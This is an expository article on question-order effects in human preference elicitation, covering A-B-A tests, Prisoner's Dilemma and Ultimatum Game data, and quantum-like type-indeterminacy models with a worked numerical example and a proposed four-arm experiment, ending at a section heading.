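# Order effects in elicited preferences: why answering one question can change the answer to a later one

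## What an order effect is, and the two games used to show it

An order effect occurs when people answer a question differently because another question came before it. Suppose an interviewer asks Ana whether she approves of how the president is doing his job, and then whether she is satisfied with the way things are going in the country. Ben hears the same questions in the opposite order. Ana approves of the president. Ben, who has just said he is dissatisfied with the country, does not. This doesn't show an order effect, because Ana and Ben may simply have different politics. But suppose a pollster randomly assigns a thousand people to the two orders, and approval is ten points lower among those who heard the country question first. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix of politics, and a gap that size is too large to put down to chance, so the order must have changed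 some of the answers.

Order effects are a problem for anyone who treats an answer as a report of what a person prefers. A table's length doesn't depend on whether a carpenter weighs it first, but a pollster who asks the same questions in two different orders can get two approval figures for one population. She can't tell from the figures which is the real one, or whether there is a real one.

*Elicitation* is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, whether by a question, a paid choice or a game. Here "question" covers all of these, so choosing a move in a game counts as answering a question. A question is *repeatable* if people give the same answer when asked it twice in immediate succession. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky, in *Measurable Systems and Behavioral Sciences*, use the physicists' term "first-kind" for this. In an *A-B-A test*, researchers ask question A, then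 question B, then A again, to see whether the two answers to A match. Two questions *commute* if their order doesn't change the joint distribution of answers, which is the share of people who give each combination (yes to both, yes to A and no to B, and so on).

The joint distribution matters because order can change it without changing the total for either question. Suppose half the people say yes to A and half say yes to B, whichever comes first. In one order, the same half says yes to both. In the other, the two answers are independent, so only a quarter say yes to both. The questions therefore do not commute, even though neither shows an order effect on its own.

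Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky list three reasons a question may not be repeatable. The person may be changing anyway, as a marathon runner's thirst changes along the course. The instrument may be noisy, or the question may combine several questions that do not commute. They assume repeatability in their theory but add that only an experiment can show whether an actual question has it. Few people seem to have run that experiment. In *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence that people always repeat their answers as very scant.

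### Groups that differ and people who switch

Discussions of order effects tend to confuse two claims. The first is that a group of people who get A first will, on the whole, answer it differently from a group who get B first. The second is that a single person who answers A and then B will answer A differently when asked again. Either can be true without the other. The table gives three invented populations, with a hundred people in each group.

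| Invented population | "Yes" to A when A comes first | "Yes" to A when B comes first | People who switch when A follows A at once | People who switch on A in an A-B-A test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B pulls A along | 60 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| B unsettles A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Coin-flippers | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

In the top row, fifteen people lean towards yes on A and no on B, and they like their answers to match. If A comes first, they say yes, change their view of B to match, and say yes to A when asked again. If B comes first, they say no to B and then no to A. This produces a clear order effect without anyone contradicting an earlier answer.

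In the "B unsettles A" row, sixty people have no settled view on A. When first asked, half say yes and half say no. They repeat their answer if asked A again immediately, but thinking about B makes them undecided again, and half of them then switch. Fifteen move from yes to no and fifteen from no to yes, so the totals don't change. The coin-flippers also produce thirty switches, but B has no effect on them because they answer A at random every time. The two populations differ only in the column for immediate repetition, so an A-B-A test without that comparison is hard to interpret.

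Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, took the top row to be the normal case for a large class of opinion questions, in which people stick to their answers whatever comes in between and order effects still occur. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, then built a model that allows both stable answers and order effects. One type of person in the model behaves exactly like the fifteen above, adjusting the belief the interviewer has not yet asked about so that it agrees with the answer just given.

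Differing definitions make the confusion worse. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky call two measurements compatible only if repeating the first after the second is certain to give the same result, which makes the A-B-A condition part of the definition. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* defines the order effect only as a difference between joint distributions and treats survival in an A-B-A test as a separate property. Keeping the two separate is safer because combining them can make a finding about groups look like a finding about individual people.

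### Other reasons why answers differ

An order effect occurs when answering one question changes the answer to a later one. It differs from a wording effect, which arises when groups are asked different questions, such as "Do you approve of the president?" and "Do you approve of the president, given the state of the country?" It also differs from an effect of how the options within one question are presented, such as a tendency to tick whichever is at the top of a list. Experimenters can deal with presentation effects by randomizing how the options appear. In a set of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, named the two moves "A" and "B" and randomly chose which letter stood for cooperation in each game.

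Random inconsistency is harder to exclude. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) reported an A-B-A test with 325 online participants and twelve pairs of issues, among them the president and the state of the country. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, and memorised three-digit numbers during the test to make it harder to recall their first answers. For each participant, Busemeyer and Wang computed the standard deviation of the change between the first and second answers to A across the twelve pairs. The average was about 10 points, with a quarter of participants below 3.5 and another quarter above 15.

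People's answers to question A did change, but it is less clear whether question B changed them. Someone who feels roughly "60" about the president may well drag a slider to 57 one minute and 65 the next. Busemeyer and Wang decided against a control group that would answer A twice in a row, because the gap between the two answers would be shorter and the first answer easier to remember. These are real difficulties, but without such a group, random answering remains a possible explanation. The wording of A also changed. The second time, it began by reminding participants that they had just thought about the other issue and asked what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT", which comes close to inviting them to reconsider.

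In pairs where answers to A and B correlated weakly, the two answers to A also correlated weakly with each other, as the researchers' model had predicted. Across the twelve pairs, these two correlations were themselves correlated at .86. Noise could also produce some of this pattern, because erratic answers to a question will correlate poorly with everything, including other answers to the same question.

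An order effect in the strict sense comes from answering the earlier question, without learning the outcome. A player who cooperates, finds out that her partner took advantage of her, and defects in the next game has learned something from the first game's result. Gächter and colleagues cite three earlier experiments in which players learned the outcome after each game, with a reported effect of this feedback on later choices in all three. In their own experiments, nobody learned any result until the end of the session.

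### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In much of the theory of order effects in preferences, the questions are two games. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without communicating. The payoffs below, in experimental currency, come from one of the games that Gächter and colleagues used.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
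| **Player 1 cooperates** | 500 each | Player 1 gets 90, Player 2 gets 600 |
| **Player 1 defects** | Player 1 gets 600, Player 2 gets 90 | 200 each |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 600 by defecting and 500 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 200 by defecting and 90 by cooperating. Defecting pays more either way, so game theorists call it Player 1's *dominant* choice. The same is true for Player 2. Two players who care only about their own money will therefore both defect and get 200 each, although both could have had 500 by cooperating.

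Real players often cooperate, even when they are anonymous and meet only once. In this game, 49% of British students cooperated, as did 59% of workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk who also played seven other versions, and 61% of workers there who played only this one. Across all eight versions, the rates ran from 28% to 64%. Cooperation depended most reliably on how much more mutual cooperation pays than mutual defection. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, had concluded from 96 earlier studies that the risk of being the only one to cooperate best explains the differences between one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues re-analysed her data using only the games in which mutual cooperation yields the largest combined payoff, the effect of risk was no longer distinguishable from zero, though only 36 games remained.

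One detail of their results bears directly on order. Four of the eight versions offer a small extra gain for defecting against a cooperator, and four offer a large one. Among the online workers who played all eight, average cooperation fell from about 54% in the low-temptation games to about 44% in the high-temptation ones. Among those who played a single game it was about 55% in both. Temptation seems to have mattered only to people who had other versions to compare it with. (Practice, or a guess at what the experimenters were after, could also play a part.)

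### The Ultimatum Game

In the *Ultimatum Game*, the *proposer* receives a sum of money and offers a share of it to the *responder*. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

The prediction for players who care only about money works backwards from the last move. The responder accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible. Unlike the prediction for the Prisoner's Dilemma, this one depends on what one player believes about the other, because the proposer has to expect the responder to accept even an insultingly low offer.

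Most proposers do not act as if they believed that. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several meta-analyses. The mean offer is 41.5% of the sum, the most common offer is half, and fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth or less. The lowest share that responders will accept averages 27.1%, and they reject about 16% of offers. An older meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, covering 37 papers, found a similar average offer of 40% and the same rejection rate.

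A 40% offer is not necessarily a sign of generosity, because a selfish proposer may also offer that much to avoid rejection. According to Schank and Miller, the rejection rate falls in roughly a straight line, from very high for the lowest offers to very low at half. If we simplify this to a straight line from certain rejection of a zero offer to certain acceptance of half, an offer of share *p*, up to one half, has a probability 2*p* of acceptance, and the proposer can expect to keep (1 − *p*) × 2*p* of the money. Offering a tenth yields 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, three tenths yields 0.42, and half yields 0.50, the maximum. A perfectly selfish proposer who expected these acceptance rates would therefore split the money equally.

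Researchers try to separate the two motives with the *dictator game*, in which the recipient cannot refuse. In *Social preferences across different populations*, Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues pooled 96 observations of the Ultimatum Game and 144 of the dictator game. The paper's conference version estimates average offers of 42.6% and 30.6% respectively, so about twelve percentage points of the typical ultimatum offer seem intended to avoid refusal. They excluded every study in which participants had already played another game, which for the dictator game they say was to avoid contagion between treatments. Their averages therefore describe people who had not played another game first, unlike players midway through an A-B-A test.

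Beliefs matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma for a different reason. A player who only wants money earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but someone who is glad to cooperate with a cooperator and hates being exploited will choose according to what she expects the other player to do. Gächter and colleagues asked participants how likely they thought the other player was to cooperate, and those who thought it more likely cooperated more, with correlations of 0.48 among the students and 0.41 among the online workers. Some of the correlation may arise because people's own choices shape their beliefs, if they assume that others are like themselves. The responder's choice in the Ultimatum Game depends least on beliefs, since she sees the offer before she decides and knows exactly how much she would lose by refusing.

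### Procedure invariance

Economists who infer preferences from choices usually rely on *procedure invariance*, the assumption that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same preference. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky quote the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who compared it to physical measurement. Under the assumption, each person has a definite ordering of the options, and different methods of elicitation all recover it. Asking A before B and asking B before A seems a clear case of two equivalent methods, so an order effect directly challenges the assumption. So does a case that Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky imagine, in which players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, play an Ultimatum Game, and then defect.

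Defenders of stable preferences can reply that, in games, an earlier task may change a player's beliefs about other people rather than her preferences. For example, a player might cooperate whenever she thinks the other player is more likely than not to do the same. Before the Ultimatum Game, she puts that chance at 70%. Working out an offer makes her dwell on how grasping strangers can be, so she lowers her estimate to 40% and defects. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to ask about beliefs as well as choices at every stage. The belief questions could have order effects of their own, and as a precaution Gächter and colleagues randomised whether the belief question or the choice came first on the screen.

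## The Prisoner's Dilemma and Ultimatum Game sequence, and the model built on it

Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky imagine a short A-B-A test. People fill in a questionnaire that amounts to a Prisoner's Dilemma against an anonymous opponent. Those who cooperate immediately get the same questionnaire again, and nearly all of them cooperate again. They then play the proposer in a simplified Ultimatum Game with two possible offers: (9,1), where they keep nine units and give the responder one, or (4,6), where they keep four and give six. Finally, they answer the Prisoner's Dilemma questionnaire once more, and a significant share of those who had cooperated now defect.

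Players who cared only about money would never cooperate, so they could not produce this pattern. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky explain it with a player who wants to encourage cooperation but doesn't like people taking advantage of her. If her optimistic side wins, she cooperates. When she faces the same question again immediately, she is still optimistic, so she feels no conflict and repeats her choice. The Ultimatum Game then raises a new conflict, and her optimism gives her no clear guidance on it. The (4,6) offer is very generous but may look stupid. The (9,1) offer is not generous, though Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky think it shouldn't seem insulting given the alternative. If she chooses (9,1), she has acted out of line with her earlier optimism. She then feels conflicted about the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and this time she may defect.

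They add that various other psychological explanations would also fit. A player who has just given away six units may feel that she has been generous enough and can now look after herself. Another may have come to expect less of strangers. A generous offer may also reflect fear of refusal, since a selfish proposer who is sure that the responder would take six units should offer (4,6) unless she thinks (9,1) has a better than four-in-nine chance of acceptance. An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by recording who made which offer. The new defectors should mostly be people who chose (9,1) if an optimistic mood has given way, and people who chose (4,6) if they feel they have already been generous enough.

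### The evidence for the example

The example is a thought experiment. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky introduce the observations with "Suppose" and give no figure for the "significant" share who switch.

The only data they mention are in a footnote, on an unpublished experiment by Dieter Balkenborg and Todd Kaplan of the University of Exeter (the footnote misspells both names). Balkenborg and Kaplan had two populations play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Ultimatum Game in opposite orders and compared how often people made each choice. According to the footnote, the first choice affected the second. It gives no frequencies, payoffs or number of participants.

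The experiment seems never to have been published. RePEc's *Dieter Balkenborg*, a list of his work in a database of economics papers, includes several papers with Kaplan on classroom experiments about bank runs and the hold-up problem, and on a technique for ranking options. None is about the order of these two games, and web searches found no such paper. One could still exist, since lists of this kind have gaps and its title might mention neither game.

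Even their full data would show only whether the two groups differed, not whether any individual reversed a choice. So Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky have a reported order effect of unknown size, and no evidence on whether cooperators become defectors.

### Fixed types and indeterminate types

The mathematical model for such cases comes from *Type Indeterminacy*, by Lambert Mogiliansky, Zamir and Zwirn. They wanted an alternative to the way economists usually represent uncertainty about a person, which goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi. In Harsanyi's approach, every player has a *type*, a complete description of her preferences, beliefs and private information. The modeller imagines that each player's type is drawn at random and that only she learns what it is. If other people are unsure whether she is a cooperator or a defector, it is only because they don't know her type, which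 is already fixed and known to her.

If each player has a fixed type, choices in two games can still be correlated. Suppose that of 1,600 players, 600 cooperate and offer (4,6), 200 cooperate and offer (9,1), 200 defect and offer (4,6), and 600 defect and offer (9,1). (Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues use these proportions in an example of two commuting decisions.) Someone who learns that a player cooperates should raise her estimate of the probability that the player will offer (4,6) from 50% to 75%. But playing one game doesn't change what a player does in the other, so half the players cooperate whichever game comes first, and everyone who cooperated before the Ultimatum Game cooperates again after it.

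In the type-indeterminacy model, a player may have no type for a game until she plays it. She always has a *state*, which determines the probabilities of her answers to every question. A state can leave an answer undetermined, not just unknown, until she chooses. Her choice settles the answer and, in doing so, changes her state.

Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky argue that choosing must change a player's state. Suppose that her state gives her a 50% chance of cooperating, and she cooperates. If the question is repeatable, her chance of cooperating when asked again immediately is 100%. The state fixes these probabilities, so her state must have changed. The argument requires an answer that is undetermined beforehand and repeatable afterwards, so it does not apply to a player with a Harsanyi type, whose real chance of cooperating was 0% or 100% all along.

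The mathematics comes from quantum mechanics because physicists had already worked out how to predict the results of measurements that change the thing measured. None of these researchers is making a claim about physics in the brain. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky say they want the formalism of quantum mechanics and not its physical content. In *Order Effects in Sequential Measurements of Non-Commuting Psychological Observables*, Atmanspacher and Römer (2012) describe attempts to explain consciousness by actual quantum processes in the brain as "entirely at variance" with their approach. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues also leave out much of the physics, using real numbers where physicists use complex ones and dropping the part of the theory that describes how a system changes between measurements.

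### How the model works

For two games with two choices each, the whole model can be drawn on a sheet of paper. The player's state is an arrow of length one from a central point. Each game is a pair of perpendicular lines through that point, called its *axes*, with one axis for each choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a cooperate axis and a defect axis. The Ultimatum Game has a (4,6) axis and a (9,1) axis, which may lie at an angle to the first pair.

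The probability of a choice is the square of the arrow's *projection* onto the axis for that choice. The projection is the length marked off along the axis by a perpendicular from the arrow's tip, and it equals the cosine of the angle between arrow and axis. A game's two axes are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the two probabilities add up to one.

Once the player has chosen, her arrow moves onto the axis of her choice. If she plays the same game again immediately, the angle is zero and she is certain to make the same choice. But an arrow on the cooperate axis usually lies at an angle to both Ultimatum Game axes, so her offer is still uncertain. Making the offer moves her arrow off the cooperate axis, so her next choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes uncertain again. If both games had the same axes, they would commute, and the model would give the same results as Harsanyi's.

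In this worked example, the cooperate axis is at 0 degrees and the defect axis is at 90. The (4,6) axis is at 30 degrees and the (9,1) axis is at 120. Every player's arrow starts at 45 degrees. These angles are invented, and nobody has estimated them from real players.

If the Prisoner's Dilemma comes first, the arrow is 45 degrees from the cooperate axis, so the probability of cooperating is cos² 45° = 0.5.

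If the Ultimatum Game comes first, the arrow is 15 degrees from the (4,6) axis. The probability of a (4,6) offer is cos² 15°, or about 0.933, and the probability of a (9,1) offer is about 0.067. A player who has offered (4,6) is now 30 degrees from the cooperate axis and cooperates with probability cos² 30° = 0.75. A player who has offered (9,1) cooperates with probability cos² 120° = 0.25. Overall cooperation is therefore 0.933 × 0.75 + 0.067 × 0.25, or about 72%.

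The same steps give the share of (4,6) offers when the Ultimatum Game comes second. Half the players have just cooperated, and 75% of them offer (4,6), while 25% of the other half, who have just defected, make that offer. In total, 50% of players offer (4,6), down from 93% when the Ultimatum Game comes first.

A player who has cooperated and then makes an offer can cooperate again in two ways. She can offer (4,6) and then cooperate, with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, or offer (9,1) and then cooperate, with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The total probability is 0.625, so 37.5% of the original cooperators defect the second time. This is the pattern in Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky's example.

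The table compares these results with the 1,600 players of fixed type.

| | Fixed types | Indeterminate types |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, dilemma first | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperate, dilemma second | 50% | 72% |
| Offer (4,6), Ultimatum Game first | 50% | 93% |
| Offer (4,6), Ultimatum Game second | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperators who cooperate again at once | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperators who cooperate again after the Ultimatum Game | 100% | 62.5% |

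An experimenter who always ran the Prisoner's Dilemma first and the Ultimatum Game second could not tell the two populations apart. In both, 37.5% of players cooperate and offer (4,6), 12.5% cooperate and offer (9,1), and the frequencies of the remaining combinations also match. To distinguish the populations, she would have to reverse the order or ask about the dilemma again.

Of 1,600 indeterminate players who take the A-B-A test, 800 cooperate at first. Of these, 600 then make the generous offer (4,6) and 200 make the stingy offer (9,1). When the dilemma returns, 150 from each group defect. Half of the new defectors have therefore just made the generous offer, which fits poorly with the explanation that the stingy offer breaks an optimistic mood. Players who offered (9,1) are three times as likely to defect, but there are only a third as many of them.

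Of the 800 players who defected at first, 300 end up cooperating, the same number as switch from cooperating to defecting. Overall cooperation is 50% on both occasions, although 600 people have changed their answer. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky mention only cooperators who defect, but in this two-axis model defectors are exactly as likely to switch as cooperators. The model also limits how often players switch. If the two games' axes are an angle θ apart, a player repeats her first choice with probability cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ, which is never below one half. This version of the model would be wrong if 60% of cooperators defected after the Ultimatum Game.

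### Interference

In the model, Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues call the gap between 50% and 72% cooperation the *interference term*, after the patterns light makes when it passes through two slits.

We can see where it comes from by calculating the probability of cooperating in the first game through the Ultimatum Game axes, without anybody playing the Ultimatum Game. The starting arrow has a projection of cos 15° = 0.966 on the (4,6) axis, and an arrow along that axis has a projection of cos 30° = 0.866 on the cooperate axis. Their product is 0.837. For the (9,1) axis, the projections are cos 75° = 0.259 and cos 120° = −0.5, and their product is −0.129. The negative sign means that this contribution points away from cooperation. Adding the two products gives 0.707, and squaring the sum gives 0.5, as before.

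If the player actually makes an offer, she takes one route or the other, so the two contributions are squared separately and then added. The squares are 0.700 and 0.017, which sum to 0.717. The interference term is the square of the sum minus the sum of the squares, or −0.217. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues suggest interpreting it through Karl Popper's idea of propensities. In this view, an undecided player has opposed leanings that can strengthen or weaken each other's effect on what she does, until she chooses and one of them disappears.

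Their own numerical example also gives 0.625, because it uses the same angles. It concerns workers in dangerous industries, who often neglect safety equipment. In one scenario, an employer imposes a dangerous task on the workers, and all of them are willing to use the equipment. In the other, the workers first choose whether to take a dangerous job, which a quarter of them do, and then decide whether to use the equipment. In this case, 62.5% are willing. Psychologists would explain this by cognitive dissonance: people who have chosen danger and think of themselves as sensible persuade themselves that the danger is small. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues present their model as a formal version of that explanation.

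The fit is only partial. Willingness falls to 25% among the workers who took the dangerous job, as the psychologists would expect, but it also falls from 100% to 75% among those who turned it down. These workers have nothing to rationalise, and if anything their refusal should make them more alert to the danger. The model cannot avoid this second drop because everyone starts on the "use the equipment" axis, so any choice that moves a worker's arrow makes her less certain to use it.

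A modeller can't pick interference terms freely, because every description of the player has to be consistent with the same starting arrow. Another illustration in *Type Indeterminacy* breaks this rule. In an experiment by Dean Pruitt, people cooperated much more in a Prisoner's Dilemma when the options were described as "3 for him" and "1 for me" than when they saw the usual table, although the payoffs were the same. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues treat forming a picture of the game as a first measurement and the move as a second. Their numbers imply 38% cooperation with the table and 40% with the other description. But they also imply two cooperation rates, about 75% and 40%, for a player who has not yet formed either picture, and a single starting arrow allows only one.

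### When the other player's choice matters

Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues treat a game as a one-time decision by a single player. They define her choice to include her beliefs about her opponent, so "cooperate" means "cooperate, given what I know about him". This leaves out one of the most likely explanations of the example, that playing the Ultimatum Game changes what a player expects of strangers.

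In *TI-games I*, Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2008) added players' expectations about each other. Each player in their example has three potential types. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates if it thinks the other player is at least 70% likely to do so, and the third always defects. These types have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% in Player 1's state, and 20%, 60% and 20% in Player 2's. The paper assumes that each potential type reasons separately, as if the player could look at the game from several points of view at once. Player 2's conditional cooperator sees a 70% chance of meeting an unconditional cooperator, which just meets its threshold, so it cooperates. Player 1's conditional cooperator can then expect Player 2 to cooperate with probability 80% (20% plus 60%), so it cooperates too. Player 1 therefore cooperates with probability 90% and Player 2 with probability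 80%.

A Harsanyi model with the same percentages gives the same result. Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky state that the two kinds of model are always equivalent for games in which both players move once, at the same time, and they count this in favour of the indeterminate-type model. It also means that no amount of data from one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas could favour indeterminate types over fixed ones.

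The two approaches make different predictions only when someone makes a series of moves. In *TI-games I*, a player first exchanges promises that can be broken without penalty. This exchange has no effect on later play in the fixed-type model, but it can in the indeterminate one, provided that the promise game and the main game don't commute. The paper's example, which is also invented, includes a case in which an uncooperative player becomes, on average, rather cooperative after exchanging promises with a tough opponent. In *A quantum-like model for complementarity of preferences and beliefs in dilemma games*, Denolf, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used experimental data from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players move in turn. They identified three ways in which people's choices and their stated beliefs influence each other, and argued that two of them are non-classical.

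### Preferences among more than three options

If the model is right about someone, she may have clear preferences in every small choice but no overall ranking. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky describe a person who faces four options but can rank only three at a time. Her state is her ranking of three of them, and asking her about a different three puts her in a new state.

Suppose a woman choosing where to eat is offered Thai, Greek or Indian, and picks Indian. Somebody then adds a pizzeria and asks her to choose among all four. She can't compare four places at once, so she first compares Thai with Greek and picks Greek. That comparison makes her less sure what she thinks of the Indian restaurant. Next she compares Greek, Indian and pizza, and she may well pick Greek, even though she chose Indian over Greek a few minutes earlier.

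Any two consecutive choices the diner makes in this story satisfy the usual consistency conditions. If she picks Greek from three restaurants, for example, she still picks it when one of the others is no longer available. Her choices become inconsistent only over a longer sequence. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky regard this as a precise form of bounded rationality, in which she has a ranking of whatever she last thought about and only probabilities for the rest.

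### A fly in a box

Order effects do not prove that preferences are indeterminate, as Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky's own favourite illustration shows. It involves no minds and no quantum physics.

A fly is in a box that two partitions divide into four rooms (left front, left back, right front and right back). An observer can ask only whether the fly is on the left or the right, and whether it is at the front or the back. To answer the first question, she has to lift the partition between front and back. The fly then moves between the front and back rooms on its side, and it could be in either when she lowers the partition. To answer the second, she has to lift the partition between left and right, which makes the fly's left-right position random.

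Suppose the first answer is "left". If the observer asks the same question a hundred times in a row, she will hear "left" a hundred times. If she asks "front or back?" in between, the chance of hearing "left" again drops to one half. The question is repeatable but fails an A-B-A test, and the two questions don't commute. In the angle model, this corresponds to two pairs of axes 45 degrees apart, the angle at which switching reaches its maximum. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky point out that an electron's spin, measured along two perpendicular directions, behaves the same way.

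Yet the fly is always somewhere. Suppose it is in the left front room before anyone asks a question. The observer will certainly get the answer "left" if she first asks whether it is on the left or right, and "front" if she first asks whether it is at the front or back. Both questions have a definite answer in advance, but their order still matters because obtaining one answer disturbs the other.

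So an order effect shows only that asking people a question affects them. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky rightly see their theory as consistent with Kahneman and Tversky's view that people construct preferences as they answer, but it is equally consistent with a player who firmly wanted to cooperate, made an offer in the Ultimatum Game, and then firmly wanted to defect. Atmanspacher and Römer argue that psychologists should expect order effects as a rule, because almost every interaction with a mental system changes it uncontrollably. They call behaviour "quantum" whenever the order of measurements matters, a definition that covers the fly's behaviour too. They also think that the arrows and angles are generally too restrictive for psychology, and that a looser mathematics of non-commuting questions would often work better.

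### Repeatability, memory and symmetry

The looser theory depends entirely on questions being repeatable, an assumption that Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky concede is not innocuous. It rules out people whose preferences are random in the sense that they choose afresh each time. It is also hard to satisfy in games, where a second round against the same opponent differs from the first because players may want to retaliate or protect their reputation. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky therefore restrict the assumption to elementary situations and immediate repetition. This is a weaker requirement than in standard economic theory, where a choice should stay the same even after other choices made in between. But a participant who sees the same questionnaire for the third time must still treat it as the same decision, and not wonder what the experimenter is after.

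A second reservation concerns memory. When an arrow swings to a new axis, nothing remains of where it was before. In the worked example, 600 of the players who offered (4,6) had cooperated in the first dilemma and 200 had defected. The model gives both groups the same 75% chance of cooperating in the last one. Their first choice, made minutes earlier, makes no difference at all. Real participants remember what they did, and many like to be consistent, so it would be astonishing if the two groups behaved alike. (An A-B-A test would show this at once, if the experimenter kept track of individuals.)

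Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky admit that this erasure is one of the theory's less attractive features, and they offer two ways to soften it. First, a person probably consists of several separate systems, and a question about one does not affect the others. Second, a coarse question, which settles only part of what is open, erases only part of what earlier answers settled. They also suggest that a person might remember her earlier choice but feel that she has changed, though they acknowledge that she must then accept changes in her tastes for which she has learned no reason. A separate difficulty is reconciling the model's requirement that answers be repeatable with order effects in real surveys.

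The model handles coarse questions with an assumption that Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues call the principle of minimal perturbation. Under this principle, someone who picks her favourite of three options does only as much mental work as she needs to, and leaves the order of the other two as unsettled as it was. They grant that this assumption is demanding, because searching for a favourite might upset everything she thought before, or might lead her to rank all three.

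Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues are most openly doubtful about symmetry. The angle between the defect axis and the (9,1) axis is the same in both directions, so the share of defectors who go on to offer (9,1) must equal the share of (9,1) proposers who go on to defect. In the worked example, both are 75%. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues discuss this pair of games and say that they do not expect the two shares to be equal in general. Checking this would take an experiment like Balkenborg and Kaplan's, with both orders. In related work, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) used question order effects to test major quantum-like models of belief, and their results did not match the predictions.

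Defenders of the approach can reply that a move in a game is a coarse measurement. Many different states might lead a player to defect, and with more than one dimension for each choice, the equality need not hold. But extra dimensions add adjustable numbers. Atmanspacher and Römer count four in the simplest general version, which has to account for six observed frequencies. The worked example has only two, the starting angle and the angle between the games, so data can contradict it. A version with enough dimensions to accommodate every failed equality would explain less of the data, even though it would fit more of it.

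Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues consider their model unnecessary when the first choice gives an obvious reason for the second to differ. In theories of addiction, for example, past choices change later preferences, and in ordinary consumer theory, buying one good affects how much a person wants its substitutes. They reserve the model for cases in which behaviour changes although nothing justifies a change of preference, and cite an experiment by Knez and Camerer in which playing a coordination game altered later play in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is debatable whether the Ultimatum Game example is such a case, since making an offer could give a player a reason to trust strangers less.

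## Does playing one game change play in the next?

An experimenter could test whether the Ultimatum Game turns cooperators into defectors by randomly assigning participants to four groups, or *arms*, and comparing them. She would pay participants for their choices, give them a new anonymous partner for every game, and withhold all results until the end. In the table, PD is the Prisoner's Dilemma and UG the Ultimatum Game. Everyone who plays the UG makes an offer, and separate recruits respond.

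| Arm | What happens | What the experimenter measures |
|---|---|---|
| PD-PD | Participants play the dilemma twice in a row | Switching with nothing in between |
| PD-filler-PD | They do a solitary task, such as sums, between the two dilemmas | Switching after a break of the same length |
| PD-UG-PD | They make an ultimatum offer between the two dilemmas | Switching after the Ultimatum Game |
| UG-PD | They make an offer, then play the dilemma once | Cooperation among people who have not yet faced the dilemma |

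The Ultimatum Game explains the switching only if cooperators switch more often after it than in both the PD-PD arm and the arm with sums. Suppose 80% of the cooperators in the PD-UG-PD arm cooperate again. If 80% also do so in the PD-PD arm, people are simply inconsistent about the dilemma, and making an offer has no added effect. If 90% do so in the PD-PD arm but only 80% after the sums, a short break is enough to explain the extra switching.

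Even then, participants who play the dilemma a second time may suspect that the experimenter wants a different answer. People in the UG-PD arm play it only once, so the experimenter can compare their choices with the first choices in the other three arms. If people in the UG-PD arm cooperate less, suspicion about repetition can't be the reason. If they cooperate equally often, the original claim could still be true, because the offer may push as many people towards cooperation as away from it.

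To distinguish a 90% repeat rate from an 80% one, the experimenter needs about 200 cooperators per arm. The usual approximation for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*) is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If half the participants cooperate at first, she has to recruit 400 people per arm, or 1,600 in all. Detecting a bigger effect would take far fewer participants. In the worked example of indeterminate types, only 62.5% of cooperators repeated their choice after the Ultimatum Game, and fewer than 40 cooperators per arm would be enough to distinguish that rate from 90%.

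She could also ask participants, after their last choice, how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. If the new defectors have become gloomier about other people than those who kept cooperating, a change of belief is the likeliest explanation. (Some may be gloomy only in hindsight, to excuse what they have just done.)

None of the experiments below has all four arms, but several have one or two, and their results together give some idea of what the full test would show.

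### Playing the same game again

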